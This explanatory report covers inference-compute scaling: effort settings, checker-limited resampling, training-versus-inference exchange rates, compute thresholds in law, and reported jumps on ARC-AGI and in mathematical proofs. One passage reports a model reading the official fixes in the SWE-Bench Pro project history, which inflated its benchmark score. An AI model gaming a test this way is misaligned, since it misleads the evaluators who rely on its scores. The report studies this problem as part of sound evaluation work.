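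Sun and colleagues therefore also analysed a larger set of results, with four runs of each of 113 programming tasks at each setting. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 90 tasks at least once at high effort and 85 at the next setting up, where it solved 7 it had previously missed but failed 12 it had previously solved. The researchers acknowledge that such reversals occurred about as often as chance would produce. Even with four runs per task, luck matters, since a model with a 20% chance of solving a task at every setting will fail all four runs 41% of the time. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports the same problem on 25 hard coding tasks, of which Sonnet 5 solved 12 at low effort, 19 at high and 17 at extra high. In reruns of ten tasks with conflicting results at high and extra high, it solved six at both settings.

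Test rules can also penalise high effort. On Terminal-Bench, a model that thinks longer may run out of time. On SWE-Bench Pro, a correct solution counted as a failure if it cost more than $5.

Other flaws make high effort look better than it is. The SWE-Bench Pro environment contained the history of each software project, which could include the official fix. Sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra high. Its score rose from 61% to 77% between those settings, but when Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, it scored 59% at both. With only 44 tasks, the test could have missed some real gain, but most of the apparent gain probably came from finding the answer.

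*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a software task on which Claude Opus 5 initially passed 29 of 31 checks, which seemed to leave room for improvement. Both failures were errors in the checker. Once the researchers corrected them, the model scored 31 out of 31 at all five effort settings, so the task was too easy to measure any benefit from more reasoning.

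Some limits do lie in the model. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on 85 visual tasks, such as counting objects in an image. Raising GPT-5.5's effort from none to extra high multiplied the cost almost a hundredfold but raised accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%. Spending 31 times as much on Anthropic's Fable 5 brought no measurable gain. The models failed to extract the right details from the image, and more reasoning about the wrong details did not help. These results cover reasoning alone, so they don't show what a model could do with tools for examining an image.

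Higher effort can improve one model's score and reduce another's. On *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, it raised Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered that of Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%. FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored lower at high effort on a set of more than 150 web research tasks. FutureSearch's follow-up on the same tasks, *Anthropic is the only frontier lab where more reasoning helps performance*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both improved at higher effort.

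Extra compute can also raise a model's overall score while making it worse at one skill. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that high effort raised the overall scores of five out of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points, but all six got worse at handling conflict. In 66 comparisons, a model gave in at high effort but not at the default setting, while the reverse happened in 37, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

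### The limit set by an imperfect checker

A user who runs several attempts still has to pick out a correct one. On General AgentBench, going from one attempt to four raised pass@k (the share of tasks solved by at least one of k attempts) by about half. When the agents had to choose among their own attempts, they gained much less, and some did worse as the number of attempts grew. GPT-5 was generally worse at judging the attempts than the models that had made them.

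Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that an imperfect checker sets a ceiling that no amount of compute can raise. Suppose a model makes attempts at a problem until a checker accepts one. Each attempt is correct with probability p. The checker accepts every correct answer, but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. Any given attempt then ends the search correctly with probability p, or wrongly with probability (1 − p)f. With unlimited attempts, the search always ends, and the chance that it ends correctly is:

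limit = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)f)

If p is 10% and f is 5%, the model returns a correct answer 10% of the time with one attempt and 55% with ten. It can never do better than 69%, because the checker will accept a wrong answer first in the other 31% of searches. The limit is much lower for problems that the model rarely solves:

| Chance that one attempt is correct | Limit if the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers | Limit if it accepts 0.1% |
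|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 69% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 50% |

Repeated attempts help most on problems the model rarely solves in a single attempt, but a poor checker also does the most harm on these problems. As a rule of thumb, most accepted answers will be wrong unless the checker accepts wrong answers less often than the model produces correct ones.

Stroebl and colleagues tested this on short programming exercises, using the exercises' ordinary tests as the checker and a much larger set of hidden tests to find which accepted programs were wrong. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, even with unlimited attempts.

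They also accounted for the harm of a wrong answer. In a simplified calculation with rates from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the model has an 87% chance of solving each easy exercise, which make up 58% of the total, and a 13% chance of solving each hard one. The checker accepts a quarter of wrong programs. One attempt then gives a correct program 56% of the time and a wrong but accepted one 11% of the time. With unlimited attempts, those figures rise to 72% and 28%. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the user should stop after two attempts, because by then most of the exercises still without an accepted program are hard ones.

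The formula applies equally to 2026 models and older ones, though stronger models have a larger p and developers may have built better checkers. It sets no limit when f is zero, as with software that verifies formal proofs. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues simulated perfect checkers for nine models and found that results kept improving with more calls to the model, in some experiments up to 50 times as many. Even then, more attempts did not always make up for a weaker model. On a set of logic problems, GPT-4o averaged 13% and solved 35% at least once in five attempts, while the reasoning model o3-mini averaged 96%.

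Attackers soon learn whether a break-in has worked, so testers cannot count on this limit to make repeated cyberattacks less dangerous. The limit offers more protection when checking an answer is slow or unreliable, as it can be for a plan that only laboratory work could confirm.

### Choosing budgets for a safety test

Higher effort usually raises average performance, so it is sensible to start with the largest budget. In the data on 113 programming tasks, Sol solved 80% of tasks with two extra-high-effort attempts, 77% with a low-effort attempt followed, if it failed, by an extra-high-effort one, and 60% with two low-effort attempts. But Kimi K3 did better on Terminal-Bench at low effort than at maximum effort, and a tester can't know in advance whether the same will be true of a particular dangerous task.

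Suppose a model has a 4% chance of completing such a task at its highest setting and a 12% chance at a medium one. Twenty runs at the highest setting would produce at least one success 56% of the time. Ten runs at each setting would do so 81% of the time, and this figure would be the same if the two chances were swapped. The split also usually costs less, because medium-effort runs tend to be cheaper.

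Testers can also save the model's work at intervals during a long run and check each version, so that a success still counts even if the model later undoes it. When a score stops rising, they should first look for runs that hit a time or cost limit and for errors in the checker. If they find neither, they should repeat the test with a different scaffold before concluding that the model has reached its limit.

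## How far inference compute can replace training compute

A user who has only a small model can often match a larger one on a task by using more inference compute on each attempt. How much inference compute it takes to replace a given amount of training compute matters for safety because several laws use training compute to identify models that might be dangerous.

### The exchange rate

When one model has ten times the training compute of another, the exchange rate is the factor by which the smaller model's inference compute must grow to match the larger model's score. If the factor is 25, a user needs 25 times as much inference compute per task, while the developer uses one-tenth of the training compute.

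The rate compares multiples, but training a model takes far more compute than running a single task. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), gives GPT-3's training as about 3 × 10²³ operations and the processing of one token as about 3 × 10¹¹. A million-token task on a model of that size would take 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. A smaller model trained with a tenth of the compute, but needing 25 times as much per task, would use an extra 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations each time, so the training saved would cover more than 37,000 tasks. An attacker with one target would therefore save a great deal of compute overall, while a company with millions of customers would use more than it saved.

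### From board games to language models

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how training and inference compute trade off in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks through self-play and saved 2,800 versions of varying strength at intervals during training. On the largest board, Jones then varied the number of positions a network searched before each move from 1 to 512. Networks trained with ten times the compute played equally well with about one-fifteenth as much compute during play.

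Jones had expected compute during play to be much "cheaper" than training compute and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. Strength also rose smoothly with compute, though Jones thought this might be peculiar to a game with such simple rules.

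Villalobos and Atkinson extended the Hex experiment and found that the rate depended on how well the program already played. At low strength, about 40 times the search made up for 10 times less training. At high strength, about 12 times the search made up for 40 times less training, and at perfect play there was nothing left to trade. They also studied other techniques, including repeated attempts and chains of thought, and estimated what users of language models such as GPT-4 could expect:

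| Type of task | Reduction in training compute | Increase in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | about 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | about 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many cheap attempts | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1 million times |

The first row leaves out tasks that depend on particular facts or very specific skills, such as rhyming. The last row is the most important for safety and has the weakest support. It comes from programming and formal proofs and extends a fitted curve over twice the range of the data. On an easier mathematics benchmark, repeated attempts eventually stopped helping. When a program had to choose ten answers to submit instead of checking them all, the trade reached only a 10-fold saving in training compute, which required about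 28 times the inference compute.

### Gains expressed as training compute

Researchers can also start with an improvement and estimate how much training compute would have achieved the same result. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called this measure the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C scores p* after the improvement, and an unimproved model would need training compute C′ to score p*, the gain is C′ ÷ C.

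"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" uses data from other researchers' papers, so it can often give only a lower bound on how much training compute an improvement can replace. For example, Toolformer, a model that could use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on some benchmarks, although GPT-3 had about 20 times the training compute. On those benchmarks, the tools therefore helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

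| Improvement | Where it helped | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | facts, mathematics, dates | over 20 | unchanged |
| Chain of thought | many benchmarks | over 9 | 10 times |
| Agent that searches among solutions | short programming exercises | over 10 | about 80 times |
| Trained checker choosing among 100 answers | one mathematics benchmark | over 26 | 200 times |

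"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" found that most of the improvements it surveyed raised benchmark performance as much as using over 5 times the training compute would have. Any extra training usually cost less than 1% of the original run. A gain equivalent to 20 times the training compute on one benchmark doesn't mean the model would improve that much on other tasks. A calculator, for example, helps a model with arithmetic but not with writing an essay.

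These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier. Developers now train chains of thought and tool use into their models, so adding them to a 2026 model would not produce the same gains. The practical advice from Davidson and colleagues is less dated. They suggested a "safety buffer", in which a developer strengthens its safeguards while a model is still somewhat short of being dangerous, in case somebody later finds a cheap way to improve it.

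### The rate in 2026

The most recent estimate comes from an August 2026 analysis that Fernando Ruiloba Portilla wrote as a fellow with MIRI's technical governance team. It does not necessarily represent MIRI's view. The analysis combines estimates of each model's training compute with public results from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis on four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), the 2025 AIME, HLE and a test of reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the results by training compute and number of tokens generated, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

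Models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The analysis reports this difference as a factor of about 25 (10^1.4), but these token counts differ by a factor of only 14. On the long-document test, the factor was about 10. All three factors are close to earlier estimates, and the evidence is too rough to choose among them.

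Counting tokens also overstates how much extra inference compute is needed to replace training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson found that the compute needed to run a model once is usually close to the square root of its training compute. By that rule, a model with ten times the training compute uses about three times as much compute per token, so factors of 14 and 25 in tokens become about 5 and 8 in compute.

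The models in this comparison differ in age, training data and amount of reinforcement learning, as well as in training compute. OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a cleaner comparison because they came out on the same day, and the larger one took about nine times the training compute. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model's score rose about five times as much as the smaller one's for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of agents, the smaller model's score rose more.

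Each of those slopes comes from only two effort settings, but the pattern is plausible. A small model can catch up with a larger one by thinking longer on tasks it can almost do. On harder tasks, it may lack the ability to use the extra tokens, in which case no amount of inference compute will raise its score to the larger model's.

Ruiloba Portilla found plateaus among models from every half-year period. The number of tokens at the best score generally grew over time, but the gain from each increase showed no consistent trend. These plateaus mostly show that the models that wrote the most did not score highest. They do not show how a single model would perform with ten times its usual token budget. AISI tested this on cyber tasks and found that scores were still rising at 50 million tokens. The data also leave out repeated attempts, the method that could allow the largest trade between inference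 and training compute.

### Larger tasks or more spending on the same task

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in February 2026 that the cost of running the best models can rise along with their abilities because they take on larger tasks, so the rise doesn't show that spending more on the same task caused the progress. Only heavier spending on the same task counts as inference scaling here, and Greenblatt proposes measuring it by the agent's cost as a share of what a person would cost.

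An invented example shows the difference:

| Model and budget | Task length at 50% success | Cost per task | Cost of a person at $120 an hour | Model's share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, small budget | 1 hour | $4 | $120 | 3% |
| Old model, large budget | 2 hours | $32 | $240 | 13% |
| New model, large budget | 8 hours | $32 | $960 | 3% |

The middle row shows that the larger budget only doubles the old model's task length. The better model accounts for the other two doublings in the eightfold increase between the first and last rows. Spending also rises eightfold between those rows, so someone who saw only those two might credit it with all of the progress.

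The mistake also distorts forecasts. The new model does an eight-hour task for $32, and if the next one improves in the same way, it will do a 64-hour task for $256. With the old model, the eight-hour task would cost $2,048, more than twice as much as hiring a person, if its cost kept rising eightfold each time the task length doubled. A forecaster who thought all progress worked this way would expect further progress to become unaffordable very soon.

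Greenblatt considers the rate in the middle row plausible for work that is easy to check. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 looked like the move from the first row to the last, with exceptions such as the models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This was a judgement, since the essay's graphs used made-up data.

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* had reached a different conclusion in December 2025. Ord used a METR chart of time horizon against spending, and divided each model's cost of reaching a given horizon by the length of that horizon. At their most economical, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 per hour of human work. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times as much as a software engineer. The models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly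 costs, which Ord took as moderate evidence that rising spending was driving part of METR's trend.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because it may overstate hourly costs in two ways. First, as Ord pointed out, METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from those of o1, and its estimates may have been several times too high. Second, a model's 50% horizon depends partly on its successes at much longer tasks. Suppose a model reaches a two-hour horizon only when the spending limit is high enough to cover a few eight-hour tasks at $40 each. Dividing $40 by two hours gives $20 an hour, even if the model usually finishes a two-hour task for $2, or $1 an hour.

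Inference scaling clearly mattered on benchmarks whose tasks stay the same. Ord's *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* divides one reasoning model's improvement on hard mathematics problems between reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Reinforcement learning added 6 percentage points with the length of reasoning held fixed, and reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28. This division attributes 82% of the gain to inference, but it is partly artificial because the reinforcement learning also taught the model to use the longer reasoning.

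Greenblatt's distinction affects which models a safety team should worry about. If a new ability came mainly from spending more on inference, anyone with an older model and enough money could already have it, but if it came mainly from a better model, the older one may be unable to reach it at any affordable price. Running both models on the same tasks with the same large budget would show which is the case.

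### Training compute as a legal trigger

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. California's count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Most of the law's duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

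Neither total includes the compute that customers use when they run the finished model. At an exchange rate of 25, a user who used 25 times the usual compute on a task could get results from a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the European threshold, like those of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵, five times the threshold. The European presumption would still not apply to the smaller model. Similarly, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could fall outside the Californian law.

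Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives a more extreme example, in which a model trained with 10²⁴ operations uses 10,000 times the inference compute and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. The arithmetic comes from a rule of thumb in the Forethought version of the essay:

effective powers of ten = powers of ten in training + 0.7 × powers of ten in extra inference

Here the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or almost 27. It implies the same exchange rate as the later MIRI estimate, because 1 ÷ 0.7 is about 1.4. Applying it across four powers of ten assumes that the model doesn't reach a plateau first, and Villalobos and Atkinson expected most single techniques to stop producing gains after one or two powers of ten.

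Ruiloba Portilla's reply depends on those plateaus. If each level of training compute limits what extra inference can achieve, a developer who wants to go beyond that limit has to train a bigger model, which will cross the training threshold. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference scaling weakens training thresholds without making them useless, and that governments should account for the possible gain from inference when they set them. MIRI's team has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. If users can get the equivalent of 10 times more training compute through inference, the cap would have to be 10²³ to keep the same abilities out of reach.

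This reply is convincing for the examination questions in the data but much less so for cyberattacks, where an attacker can easily check whether an attempt worked and try again. Villalobos and Atkinson named hacking as one of the few important tasks that might allow the very large trades in the last row of their table. Regulators can still use a training threshold to decide which developers to look at first, but a model's being below the threshold is poor evidence that it is safe.

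Fixed training-compute thresholds also become less effective as algorithms improve, regardless of inference compute. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of 16 to about 60 each year, depending on the averaging method. Even if the true rate were far lower, models below a fixed threshold would keep getting more capable.

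By October 2025, Ord was writing that inference scaling complicated the use of thresholds, no longer that it threatened to "break" it. The models with the most training compute also benefit from inference, so they are still likely to be the most capable. Ord suggests adding a second threshold at around 10²⁴ for models whose developers have trained them to use large inference budgets. This would cover the models most able to exploit the gap but make the rules more complicated. Counting each user's inference compute would be harder still, because the law would then regulate how people use a model instead of the model itself.

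Ord also suggests testing what models can do with a large inference budget and regulating them based on the results, much as developers do with their own capability thresholds. The EU's AI Office could adopt this without a new law because it can already designate a model as a systemic risk based on its abilities. California could not do so under SB 53 as passed.

### Inference compute that becomes training compute

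Developers can also use inference compute to make the next model better. The developer runs a model on problems with a large inference budget, uses a checker to select the best answers, and trains a new model on them. The new model learns to produce similar answers with less reasoning, and the developer can then repeat the process with the new model. Researchers call this loop iterated distillation and amplification.

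Training a network on the results of its own searches worked very well in Go. AlphaGo Zero began with an untrained network and played 25,000 games against itself with the help of a search. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen, and repeated the cycle for 40 days. The final program had a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the network was rated 3,055, about professional level, so it could do in a single step most of what had once required a long search.

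Go has exact rules and a clear winner, but it is uncertain how far the loop can improve language models. It should work best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Ord noted in 2025 that no developer was known to have run the full loop successfully with a language model, though OpenAI had reportedly trained o3 on o1's output.

Ruiloba Portilla found that the conditions for this loop were improving. Developers were training smaller models on more data than the standard formula recommends, and the median cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of benchmarks was falling 73-fold a year. Both trends make it cheaper to generate training data. But developers would want small, cheap models anyway to serve customers, so neither trend shows that the loop is running.

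European law counts some of the compute used to generate training data. Under the European Commission (2025) guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. It doesn't have to count compute used to generate publicly accessible data. If a developer uses 5 × 10²⁴ operations to generate data and 6 × 10²⁴ to train on it, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ if the data stay private, just above the 10²⁵ threshold, but only 6 × 10²⁴ if they are public. The Californian definition does not list data generation.

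Villalobos and Atkinson proposed that testers run a current model with extra inference compute to preview what later models will do at lower cost. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. At that rate, a dangerous task that requires a $10,000 run today might cost $1,000 to $2,000 in a year and $100 to $400 in two years.

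## Reported jumps in real models

The best-known jumps in AI performance come from launches and announcements. A launch usually changes several things at once, because the new model has different training and often gets a larger budget and a new scaffold. Readers can judge whether extra inference compute caused a higher score by checking whether the model stayed the same, whether inference compute was the only thing that changed, and whether anyone reported a result at a lower budget. A forecast made beforehand shows whether the gain was unexpected.

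### o3 on ARC-AGI

For years, language models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's first set of visual puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. An early version of o1 then reached 18%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results*. In December 2024, OpenAI had ARC Prize test a preview of its next reasoning model, o3, at two compute settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results for 100 unpublished puzzles:

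| | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Total tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The costs are estimates, which ARC Prize later recalculated at the price of a related product, o3-pro.

The model wrote about 56,000 tokens per sample at both settings, so OpenAI used the extra compute for more attempts rather than longer reasoning. At the higher setting, the model made about 171 times as many attempts, and the system chose among them. ARC Prize suspected that a second model judged the candidates, but could only speculate.

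The comparison between the two settings is a fair test of inference compute because the same model attempted the same puzzles in both. Its score rose by 11.8 points on the unpublished puzzles, or about five points for each tenfold increase in compute, and by 8.7 points on 400 public puzzles. Each additional unpublished puzzle that o3 solved cost about $38,000, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

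But the result became famous for the much larger jump from 5% or 18%, and o3 had already made most of that jump at the lower setting. o3 was a new model, and OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training, so it couldn't tell how much the training had helped. It thought extra compute could not have brought GPT-4 to such scores.

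Even the lower setting used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle, a lot for a small grid. Without a run at a few thousand tokens, nobody can tell how much of the 75.7% score depended on long reasoning. The new model and its large token budget probably both mattered, since older models could do little with so many tokens.

Nobody seems to have forecast o3's score. ARC Prize had noticed the straight line in OpenAI's chart for o1 and asked how far it would continue, but it still called the result surprising.

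The model that OpenAI released as o3 in April 2025 scored much lower than the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model, which it had tuned for use in products and had not trained directly on the puzzles. Users also had less inference compute available than the preview did. Because several things changed at once, the drop is weak evidence about the effect of any one of them.

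At high effort, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those answers were right. Reporting 82% as the score would have shown a 29-point jump over medium effort. But ARC Prize had counted seven missing answers as wrong at medium effort, and doing the same at high effort would have given a score of about 30%, 23 points below medium. ARC Prize kept the high-effort results off its leaderboard, partly because the answers that came back soonest were more often correct.

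### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4

A single score can also hide an improvement. Noam Brown of OpenAI says GPT-5.5's headline scores in 2026 looked modest beside GPT-5.4's until one compared the two models at equal token budgets. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, GPT-5.5 uses significantly fewer tokens to complete the same tasks in Codex, the company's programming tool.

Suppose an older model scores 70% using 100,000 tokens per task, and a newer one scores 73% using 40,000. The scores differ by only three points, but if the older model scores 58% when limited to 40,000 tokens, the gap at equal token budgets is 15 points. A buyer might care more about the gap at equal cost, which will be different if the models' prices per token differ.

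In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown argued that single-number benchmarks obscure trends that matter for safety, and proposed plotting performance against compute. His comparison changed the model and held compute equal, so the gain came from the new model. The general point is sound, although Brown works for the company that sells the model and the size of the gap depends on which tests and budgets he chose.

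GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with parallel scaling, so a tester could measure the effect of that extra compute by comparing their scores on the same tasks with the same tools.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions. An agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. When OpenAI launched Astra in September, it listed Astra's score of 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% and explained in a footnote that Astra had used a scaffold with two changed settings. The comparison spread without the footnote. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage omitted it.

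ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two scaffolds at six effort levels. In the standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other scaffold, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost |
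|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Extra compute explains none of the difference between the best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, because the higher-scoring run cost 28% less. At maximum effort, the adapter raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. ARC Prize also found that the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both scaffolds.

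The standard results also show that an effort setting is a poor measure of total compute. From low to maximum effort, Astra's score rose by 45 points while the cost fell by about $12,000, probably because a model that thinks harder about each move needs fewer moves and so makes fewer requests. Someone who plotted these scores against spending might conclude that more compute made Astra worse.

OpenAI had found the same scaffold effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with this scaffold and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages. With these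 changes, it also wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimated the average human tester's score at 48%.

Anyone who knew of this experiment could have predicted that Astra would gain from the adapter, but probably not that its score would be nearly perfect. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from AI, but with the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Scores can therefore rise sharply when a model understands games that confused earlier models.

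The new model also accounts for a large part of the rise. In the standard scaffold, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, a difference of 55 points, and the adapter added another 37. ARC Prize's *Results* page shows only the combined effect, with 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on July 9 and 99.95% for GPT-6 on September 2. Google and Anthropic both had models above 97% by November 9.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's July results by saying that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. That is reasonable for ranking companies, but a safety team needs to test with the best scaffold it can build, because a capable attacker will do the same.

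### Mathematical proofs

A computer or a group of experts can confirm a proof, so a mathematical result is strong evidence of what a model can do. But to find out how much compute the model needed, someone has to run it on the same problem with less.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum number grows only barely faster than n. For infinitely many values of n, the model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

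The model was general-purpose and had no scaffold for searching through proof strategies. After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of inference compute. The internal model succeeded only about half the time at the largest token budget, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*.

Rybin (2026), in *On LLM Math Capabilities*, compared OpenAI's curve with what repeated attempts would achieve and found that longer reasoning helped more, which suggests that the model built on its earlier reasoning rather than just getting more chances to succeed. For example, if a model succeeds in 10% of runs, two runs give it a 19% chance of at least one success, so a single run of twice the length is a better use of the tokens only if it succeeds more than 19% of the time.

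This is the best evidence among these mathematical results that inference compute mattered, but the model used little of it. OpenAI published a 120-page summary of the model's reasoning. Rybin assumed that the full reasoning was 20 times as long, or at most 1 to 2 million tokens, and put its cost at no more than $100. If half of such runs fail, the average cost of a success is about $200. That excludes what OpenAI spent on the other problems it gave the model.

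Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so few would have predicted the result. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had briefly considered a similar approach but gave it up because such attempts take a long time and often fail. A model can try many unpromising approaches. Soon after the announcement, another mathematician got GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture by giving it a small hint. This suggests that the internal model was not far ahead, although the hint replaced some of the search, so GPT-5.5 may not have been able to find the proof alone.

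A later set of results is harder to interpret. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI published an internal version's solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the details and reactions. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000, or $200 per problem. Brown said that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success, but had not spent much on each and could use much more inference compute.

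OpenAI did not publish an older model's results on the same problems. Levent Alpoge, a mathematician, then gave the ten problems to Anthropic's Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and had solutions to five within a day. Fable was already available, so part of the surprise came from how few people had asked a model these questions. Alpoge did have the advantage of knowing that an AI model could solve the problems.

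The one failed attempt on record was by Henry Yuen, who had worked for years on one of the ten problems. He had tried GPT-5.5 on it a month earlier and seen little progress. GPT-5.5 was an older model, and Yuen's account doesn't give the token budget, so the attempt could have failed because of weaker abilities, too few tokens or the way Yuen set up the task.

Longer runs raise the same difficulty. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns limits on quantum computers' advantage over ordinary ones. The Quantum Insider reported that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. A run's length is a weak guide to how much compute it used, because a hundred agents working for a day may use more compute than one agent working for a month.

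Success on the third day also doesn't show that the system needed three days in a row. Suppose it had a 30% chance of finding the proof each day, however long it had already worked. It would then succeed within three days 66% of the time, and three separate one-day runs would do equally well. If the system instead spent two days proving smaller results needed for the final argument, a one-day run would have had almost no chance. Several one-day runs by the same system could distinguish between these explanations.

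Run lengths have grown. In *RL for LLMs*, Brown says that o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes and OpenAI's gold-medal mathematics model for hours, while scaffolds now run for days or weeks. The models also improved at every step, so we cannot tell from this trend how much of the progress came from longer runs.

### Sorting the cases by cause

| Reported change | Same model? | Only inference compute changed? | Lower budget reported? | Predicted? | Main cause |
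|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 76% to 88% | Yes | Apparently | Yes | No | Compute |
| Unit distance problem, more successes with more tokens | Yes | Apparently | Yes | No | Compute |
| GPT-4o to o3 preview, 5% to 76% | No | No | No | No | New model, with an unknown share from its budget |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 at equal budgets | No | No, held equal | Yes | Not known | New model |
| Sol to Astra in the standard scaffold, 8% to 63% | No | No | Yes | No | New model |
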